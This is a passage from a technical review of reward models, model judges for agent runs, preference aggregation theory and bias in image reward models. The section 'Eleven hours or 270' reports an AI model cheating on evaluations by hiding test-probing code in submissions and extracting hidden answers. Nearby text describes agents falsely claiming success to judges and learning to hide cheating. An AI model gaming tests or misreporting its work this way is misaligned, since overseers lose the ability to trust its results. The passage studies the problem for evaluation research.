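Combining judges made their verdicts more reliable but left many cases undecided. When three combinations of model and prompt had to agree, 90% of their "success" verdicts and 93% of their "failure" verdicts were right, but they reached a verdict on only about two-thirds of the runs and fewer than half of the steps. The team hadn't tested whether agents learn well from the cases they agreed on, which are probably the easier ones.

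### Failures that look like successes

Later judges are much more accurate. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 new runs from the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. A harder subset of 284 runs comes mostly from the disputed runs.

| Judge | All runs | Hard runs | Failures detected among hard runs |
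| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 57.0% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 69.4% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

Since 70% of the hard runs are failures, a judge that rejected every run would match the best accuracy in the table. The direction of the errors is more useful. Overall, the judges wrongly accepted runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected them, typically when the agent claimed to have finished but hadn't.

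Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Removing all the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of the verdicts, no more than running the same judge twice with some randomness. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The agent's account therefore helps the judge on average, but it misleads the judge when the agent is wrong about whether it succeeded.

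Rosset and colleagues tackle the same problem by giving screenshots priority over the agent's claims. Their system writes a rubric before it sees the run, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and searches separately for unrequested side effects. It wrongly accepted between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and at least 45% for two earlier systems. This is consistent with the small effect of screenshots in *OSReward*, which mainly varied how many of the final frames a judge saw. An agent may have deleted a backup before the last three frames, or even before the last sixteen.

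The best judges are also expensive. Reinforcement learning with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 runs per task needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues trained a small open judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, that would cost about $68 for the same number. It detected 57.6% of the hard failures, up from 14.1% before training. Its training labels came from runs on which several strong models agreed. Requiring agreement removes errors on which the models differ, but Sun and colleagues also found that judges tend to make the same mistakes, which agreement can't remove.

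### Two runs side by side

A pairwise test is closer to how preferences are used in training. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, a test with 1,171 pairs of runs by agents that call tools such as search services. Each run is recorded as text, including every call and its result. Both runs in a pair have the same task and tools. The pairs cover planning, recovering from errors, requests the agent should refuse, and requests the tools can't help with.

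About 70% of the runs come from different models attempting each task several times, so their mistakes occurred naturally. Another 8% contain a fault that a program inserted by rule, such as a dropped budget limit or a failed call repeated unchanged. For the remaining 22%, a language model made a small change to the text of a good run, such as going back to a condition the user had since revised. The model left the recorded calls and results alone, so a judge can't detect the fault from a missing call.

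Three model judges scored each run from 1 to 5, and a further comparison by a model had to confirm the order of each pair. Two people also compared 291 of the pairs and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the type of task. This kappa does not measure whether people agree with the models' labels, so the accuracies below partly measure how well one model predicts other models' verdicts.

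| Judge | How it judges | Average | Hard planning, several requests | Error recovery | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Plus | General model, pairwise | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | General model, pairwise | 68.5% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% |
| RRM-32B | Trained judge, pairwise | 66.5% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Trained judge, pointwise | 69.2% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% |
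| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | Trained judge, pointwise | 66.5% | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% |

No type of judge is clearly best. GPT-5 was the best at recognising a proper refusal and no better than guessing at hard planning, but those results come from only 51 and 73 pairs respectively. Qwen-Plus has the highest average, but it was also among the models that generated the runs, which could have raised or lowered its score.

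Long runs were harder to judge, but how much harder depends on whether length is measured in tokens (pieces of words) or conversation turns. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several pairwise judges did worse than chance. A pairwise judge has to read both runs, so its input reaches this length sooner. But the longest single run has fewer than 30,000 tokens and the average is below 7,000, so the sharp fall was measured on few pairs. On runs with more than 30 turns, the general models still reached 65.8% accuracy, while pointwise judges fell to 52.0%.

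Some of the judges' mistakes would teach an agent bad habits by rewarding unhelpful activity. The judges tended to prefer runs with unnecessary tool calls over direct answers, and they gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. They also favoured agents that completed the original plan after the user had changed the request.

A judge that is right on 70% of pairs can still be useful for choosing among attempts. In a separate test of tool use, Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task four times. Picking an attempt at random scored 49.3, and picking a correct attempt whenever there was one scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus's picks scored 55.1, achieving about half of the possible gain over random picking.

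### Training on comparisons between failures

Developers often train coding agents with a reward of 1 if the final code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. When every run in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from them, even if one run found the faulty function and another never opened the right file. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to tell such runs apart.

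After a group of attempts at the same task, the model being trained compares the failed runs in pairs. It picks the run in each pair that made more useful progress and labels its preference slight, clear or strong. Its input includes the actions and shortened results, but not the agent's reasoning. It also includes the correct fix, which the agent did not have, so this isn't purely a model judging its own work. A Bradley–Terry fit that gives stronger preferences more weight turns the choices into scores, which another formula converts into extra rewards between −0.15 and 0.15. A passing run still receives 1, so it always ranks above a failing one.

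The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after training on tests alone and after training with the comparisons added.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live Lite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0 → 33.2 | 7.1 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1 → 34.7 | 6.3 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4 → 35.5 | 7.7 → 8.6 |

All six results improved by one to three points. Random extra rewards of the same size gave 30.9% on SWE-bench Verified after 270 steps, so the smaller model's gain there didn't come just from making the rewards unequal. The reported error margins cover repeated tests of a trained model, not repeated training, and the larger model's gain of 1.1 points falls within those margins.

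The limit of 0.15 also restricts the extra reward less than it seems to. Suppose four failed runs receive 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. If training subtracts the average of the other runs, the best failure has an advantage of 0.20, while a single passing run among three failures with no extra reward would have 1. GRPO instead subtracts the average of all four runs and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.41 and 1.73. The best failure then counts almost as much as a success, so a mistaken ranking would do more harm.

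*Davinci-Tool* (2026) builds pairs from single decisions instead. It saves the state of the system partway through a run, tries several actions from that state, and lets the same agent continue after each one. If a check at the end gives two actions different results, they become a preference pair. Both actions start from the same situation, which removes a difficulty with the robot clips in the previous section. But the quality of the pair depends on the check. If the method saved the state when the disk was full, and the check tested only whether the report was there, deleting the backup would be the preferred action.

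### Eleven hours or 270

The same problem can determine how capable an agent appears. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it succeeds at in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

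METR (2026) reports that it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

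| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model delivers within the rules, but an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the agent passes the check, whether or not it cheats. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

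A software agent can sometimes open the scoring program and read the answers, because it acts on the same system that holds its tests. An image generator has no such access, though it can still exploit what the score fails to measure. The agent also writes much of the record that a model judge relies on, so a false claim of success can change the verdict without the agent tampering with any files.

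Rewarding these attempts in training would teach the agent to cheat. Penalising them teaches it to avoid only the cheating that the grader detects, and rewards it for hiding the rest better. METR raises a similar concern that future models might show fewer visible faults because they have learned to escape detection.

### Programmed checks and model judges

A programmed check can read details that screenshots don't show, such as the size of a file. It returns the same result every time, and an agent's confident closing message doesn't affect it. But someone has to write a check for each task, and it covers only what that person anticipated. It usually can't assess an old recording either, because the system it would inspect no longer exists.

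A model judge can assess open-ended requests and old recordings, and it can detect a deletion that nobody thought to check for. But it is lenient and costly, and it can give a different verdict when it judges the same run again. When Sun and colleagues compared judges with the programmed checks of existing benchmarks, even the best judges disagreed with the checks on about a quarter of desktop runs. Not all of these disagreements are the judges' errors, because the checks are imperfect too.

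A model judge isn't necessarily independent of tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a model that judges coding runs without running the code. It learned from more than 400,000 runs labelled by tests, so it can apply what it learned to tasks without tests, but it can also miss the same kinds of errors the tests missed. A run that ends in a correct result may still be a poor example to imitate. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) makes this point about coding agents trained to copy recorded runs, since they copy the intermediate steps along with the final fix.

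Combining a check with a judge can use the strengths of both, but the order matters. Wu and colleagues apply the tests first and use the judge only to rank runs with the same test result. This protects training from a judge that prefers an elegant failure to a working fix. But if the check looked only for the report, the judge could not rank the agent that stopped above the one that deleted the backup. Correcting that would require a veto, like the ones Arena used for faulty images, that removes a run's credit for passing when a separate search finds serious unrequested damage.

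## Whose preferences the signal represents

A reward model fitted to many people's votes returns one score, even for pairs on which they disagreed. Disagreement is common; ImageReward's annotators chose differently about a third of the time. What the score represents depends on why people disagreed.

Some disagreement comes from inattention. Suppose one vote in five is a coin toss, and attentive raters prefer picture $A$ 70% of the time. $A$ then wins 66% of the votes. More votes will confirm that $A$ is ahead, but the win rate will settle at 66%, so the fitted gap between the pictures will stay too small unless the developer can estimate how many votes were careless.

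Raters may also interpret the question differently. Asked which picture is "better", one person checks for the umbrella the prompt requested, while another compares the lighting. A clearer question can remove this disagreement, whereas collecting more votes only measures how many people interpret the question each way. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that changing the instructions measurably changed the bias in the recorded choices.

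Finally, people can pay attention, understand the question and still want different things. Collecting more votes then gives a more precise estimate of how opinion is divided but can't remove the disagreement.

When each person votes once, an even split can mean that people are indifferent or that they form two firm camps, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Asking everyone about the same pair again would help distinguish the two, because indifferent people would repeat their answer about half the time, while people with firm views would nearly always repeat it.

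The main image collections offer little material for such checks. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) report in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* that ImageReward's collection has one rating per image, and Pick-a-Pic's and HPSv2's have about two. They built their own collection, PAMELA, in which 15 people rated each of about 5,000 generated images. Their model's accuracy at predicting which of two images a person preferred rose from 66% to nearly 80% when they left out pairs that the person had rated similarly. Many of the model's apparent errors were therefore on pairs that the person hardly distinguished.

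The causes of disagreement are just as hard to separate for music. In a small test by TuneJury's developers, the two judges agreed with each other more than with the public votes. The public's tastes may differ from the judges', or some of the public votes may have been careless.

### Six against four

Suppose ten raters compare two images and always choose the one they prefer. Six slightly prefer $A$, and four strongly prefer $B$.

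| | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four | Average value | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image $A$ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Image $B$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 40% |

Each of these votes records which image someone preferred but not by how much. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to them puts $A$ ahead by 0.41, so training pushes the generator towards $A$, although $B$ has the higher average value.

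This is a mistake only if the developer wants to maximise average value and can compare one person's 0.9 with another's 0.6. A developer who wants to please as many people as possible should choose $A$. Averages also ignore how value is shared. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one output worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first.

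### Distortion as lost average value

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value a training method can lose in this way. They call the measure distortion, a term from the theory of voting that has nothing to do with perceptual distortion. If $\bar u(y)$ is the average value of output $y$ to the population and $\hat p$ is the trained generator, then

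$$\text{distortion} = \sup \frac{\max_{p}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\bar u(y)]}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}[\bar u(y)]} .$$

The maximum runs over all generators within the permitted distance from the base model, and the supremum over all populations, base models and permitted distances. A distortion of 1 means the method never loses anything. The ten raters alone give a ratio of 0.66/0.40, or 1.65.

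The theorems assume that person $i$ gives each output $x$ a value $u_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, and chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u_i(a) - u_i(b)))$. Each person thus follows a separate Bradley–Terry model, and a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, allows unlimited votes, and lets the generator take any distribution within the permitted distance.

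Randomness in the choices helps here because raters choose more consistently when their preference is stronger, so the votes carry some information about strength. With $\eta = 5$, the six raters choose $A$ only 62% of the time, while the four choose $B$ 98% of the time, so $B$ wins 62% of all votes. $A$ wins a majority only when $\eta$ is above about 16.

Some loss is still unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people value one special picture at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special picture at 0 and every other at 0.1. With $\eta = 5$, every pair of pictures splits the votes almost exactly 50–50, yet the special picture's average value is 0.20 and every other picture's is 0.08. If each person supplies one comparison, the votes can't identify the special picture. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that, with many possible outputs, no method can guarantee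 a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about 2.5 for $\eta = 5$.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, and for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, twice the limit. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same distortion because it is equivalent to RLHF in this setting. Diffusion-DPO only approximates DPO, so the result applies less precisely to it. Nash learning, which trains on a pairwise preference model instead of a score, reaches the limit exactly.

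RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$ when the generator has to stay near its base model. For example, suppose 97% of people value picture $A$ at 0.2, $B$ at 0 and $C$ at 1, while 3% value $B$ at 1 and the other two at 0. With $\eta = 5$, $A$ beats $B$ in 71% of direct comparisons. But $B$ beats $C$ 3.6% of the time, while $A$ beats $C$ 3.2% of the time, because the 3% strongly prefer $B$. If nearly all the votes come from comparisons with $C$, the fitted scores put $B$ above $A$. If the base model also almost never makes $C$, training favours $B$ over $A$, even though $B$'s average value is 0.03 and $A$'s is 0.19.

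In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute this exponential loss to the mismatch between the outputs people compared and those the base model produces. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. For a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, the paper shows that in a representative case the distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\eta$ times the size of the mismatch. Without a mismatch, RLHF reaches the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. This is another reason to collect votes on the generator's own pictures.

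All these results concern the worst case. They don't measure how much average value a real image generator loses, which would require knowing how strongly people feel about its pictures.

### Who rated the pictures

The voters also have to resemble the people who will use the generator. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced where LAION's aesthetic predictor got its ratings. Developers have used this predictor both to evaluate generators and to select training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion, so its scores can affect a generator before preference training begins.

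| Source of ratings | Share of images | Raters | Median ratings per image | What they rated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVA | 60% | Members of an English-language photography contest site | 201 | Photographs entered for a set theme |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 34% | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 | Generated images, without a theme |
| LAION-Logos | 6% | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 | Images with text, such as logos |

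In the second collection, the 50 most active people supplied 87% of the ratings. The predictor also combines answers to different questions. A contest vote compares a photograph with others on the same theme, and photographs on themes such as fear tend to receive lower scores. The predictor treats those scores as ratings of how much people liked a picture. LAION's founder chose the model's structure and the mix of data largely by his own taste.

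Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the departments of Islamic, Egyptian or African art. The predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures, and these departments hold many three-dimensional objects, so culture isn't the only explanation. No Greek or Roman work reached 6.5 either, and only one of 37,709 images from the department of European sculpture and decorative arts did.

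Style clearly affected which paintings reached the threshold. On WikiArt, a collection of mostly modern Western art, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of city streets, reached it, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings. *Position* (2025) reports a related problem with reward models, which penalised images that faithfully followed requests for unconventional aesthetics and scored historically important artworks far below AI-generated images.

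### Race and gender

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to the people in a picture when an optimiser raises the picture's score. They kept three generators' weights fixed and adjusted only the starting noise. For each test of race, they first searched for noise that produced a person from a particular group in response to a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised that noise to raise a reward model's score.

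Among pictures that initially showed a non-White person, 89% showed a White person after optimisation for HPS, according to an automatic classifier. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for plain CLIP. Most pictures that initially showed a White person still did after optimisation.

The starting noise was unusual, so any change might have returned a picture to the generator's default. But when the researchers minimised the scores instead, the drift towards White faces disappeared, which suggests that the scores determined the direction. A weakness of the study is that the classifier also uses CLIP, so an optimiser working on a CLIP-based score could change the classification more than the face. That would explain less of ImageReward's result, since ImageReward is built on BLIP.

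In a separate test with prompts that specified the person's gender, optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. None of these experiments retrained a generator, so they show the direction in which optimising for a score shifts the output, but not how large the shift would be after training.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, scores tended to be higher for women in jobs that mostly women hold in the United States and for men in jobs that mostly men hold. The effect was weaker when a uniform or workplace was visible, perhaps because the picture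 then showed the occupation more clearly.

These biases may come from the reward model's raters, the pictures they compared or the network it was built on. CLIP was never trained on preference votes, yet it also pushed pictures towards White faces. These audits can't show how much each source contributed.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reports that preference training made generated faces more attractive and less varied, and shifted them towards young, female and lighter-skinned people. A correction to the scores reduced their dependence on attractiveness, but it relied on an attractiveness predictor with its own biases.

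Newer generators don't all show this tendency. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compared faces from 27 generators with photographs, using three automatic measures of attractiveness. Faces from thirteen generators scored more than one standard deviation above the photographs on average, but three recent commercial generators showed no gap or a negative one. Midjourney's gap fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8. The comparison covers whole systems, so it can't show how much preference training contributed to the gap or to its decline.

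### A score for each person

When users' tastes differ, a model can predict each user's ratings separately instead of pooling them. Maerten and colleagues' model predicts a user's rating of a picture from the picture, its prompt and a description of the user. For a new user, it needs 15 rated pictures. It finds the five known users with the most similar visual tastes and combines what it has learned about them.

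The personal model predicted new users' individual preferences with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. The gain is small partly because people agree about many pairs. Where two users chose opposite pictures, a single score must be wrong for one of them, so its accuracy averages 50%. On these pairs, the personal model reached 61% for users in its training data, but only 55% for new users.

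Maerten and colleagues also used the scores to improve prompts, with a language model proposing new wordings and a score selecting among the results. In 7,650 comparisons, people gave the pictures these Elo ratings:

| How the prompt was chosen | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| Personal score for the viewer | 1,065 |
| Personal score for someone else | 1,038 |
| Original prompt | 1,016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
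| Q-Align | 922 |

The top rating implies that viewers would choose a picture tailored to them over the original 57% of the time, but only 54% of the time over one tailored to someone else. Nearly half of the gain therefore did not depend on the viewer's own taste. The pictures were tailored to six users, all of whom had supplied training data, so the benefit for new users could be smaller.

Scores for groups need less data from each person but rest on cruder assumptions. When Maerten and colleagues set the user description to younger people, the selected pictures became more saturated. They conclude that the saturation favoured by general reward models reflects the taste of dominant groups of raters. That is possible, but the evidence is the model's prediction of young people's taste, not their own votes. Applying that prediction to every young user would also replace a general average with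 a group average.

A less resource-intensive approach keeps several existing scores separate and learns only how much weight each user gives them. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) reports about 90% accuracy from a limited number of comparisons per user. However, the users were simulated, and their choices followed a weighted sum of the same scores, so the result shows that the method can recover the weights when users choose that way. Real users may care about something that none of the scores measures. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) instead uses a model to infer a user's criteria from a few past choices, without retraining for each user. The model can name criteria that aren't on a fixed list, but it has to write out a chain of reasoning to judge each pair.

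All these methods require a record of each user's choices, and some also use personal details such as age and nationality. They don't help with a picture that many people will see, such as a poster, because someone still has to decide whose taste counts.

### Other ways to count the votes

For shared pictures, the developer can change how training combines the votes. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry model already applies a voting rule. Given unlimited votes and a score that can be set independently for each output, the model ranks outputs by their average win rate against the other candidates, which is the Borda count, known from elections since the eighteenth century.

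The Borda count is sensitive to near-copies. In the example with ten raters, suppose there is also $B'$, a copy of $B$ that everyone likes slightly less than $B$ but that the same raters prefer to $A$. $A$ still wins 60% of its comparisons, but $B$ now takes first place with an average of 70%, because it wins 40% against $A$ and 100% against $B'$. Adding a slightly worse copy of $A$ instead would raise $A$'s average to 80%. Generators often make several similar pictures from one prompt, so the ranking can depend on which kind of picture is more common.

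One remedy gives less weight to outputs that have many close neighbours. Its guarantee depends on how closeness is measured, so for images someone would again have to decide whether a red circle is closer to a red square or to a blue circle.

A further difficulty is that a real reward model computes all its scores from the same weights. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model which scores items by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank $b$ above $a$ even when every rater prefers $a$. The model may have to get that comparison wrong to fit the others as well as possible.

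The Copeland rule counts how many other outputs each output beats by majority vote. The maximal lotteries rule, which underlies Nash learning, assigns each output a probability so that no other mixture of outputs would win more than half the votes against the resulting mixture. If three pictures beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, each gets a third of the probability. Exact copies of an output don't affect this rule, though near-copies still can. The case for both rules here is mathematical, and Nash learning also needs a pairwise model and more complicated training.

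Neither rule would choose $B$ for the ten raters, because both use only the shares of votes, and $A$ has 60%. Choosing $B$ requires evidence of how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of tastes in a population, if those tastes follow a fairly simple model. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strong their preferences are. Raters can report strength directly through ratings, but they use the scale differently from one another, and their use of it drifts as they go.
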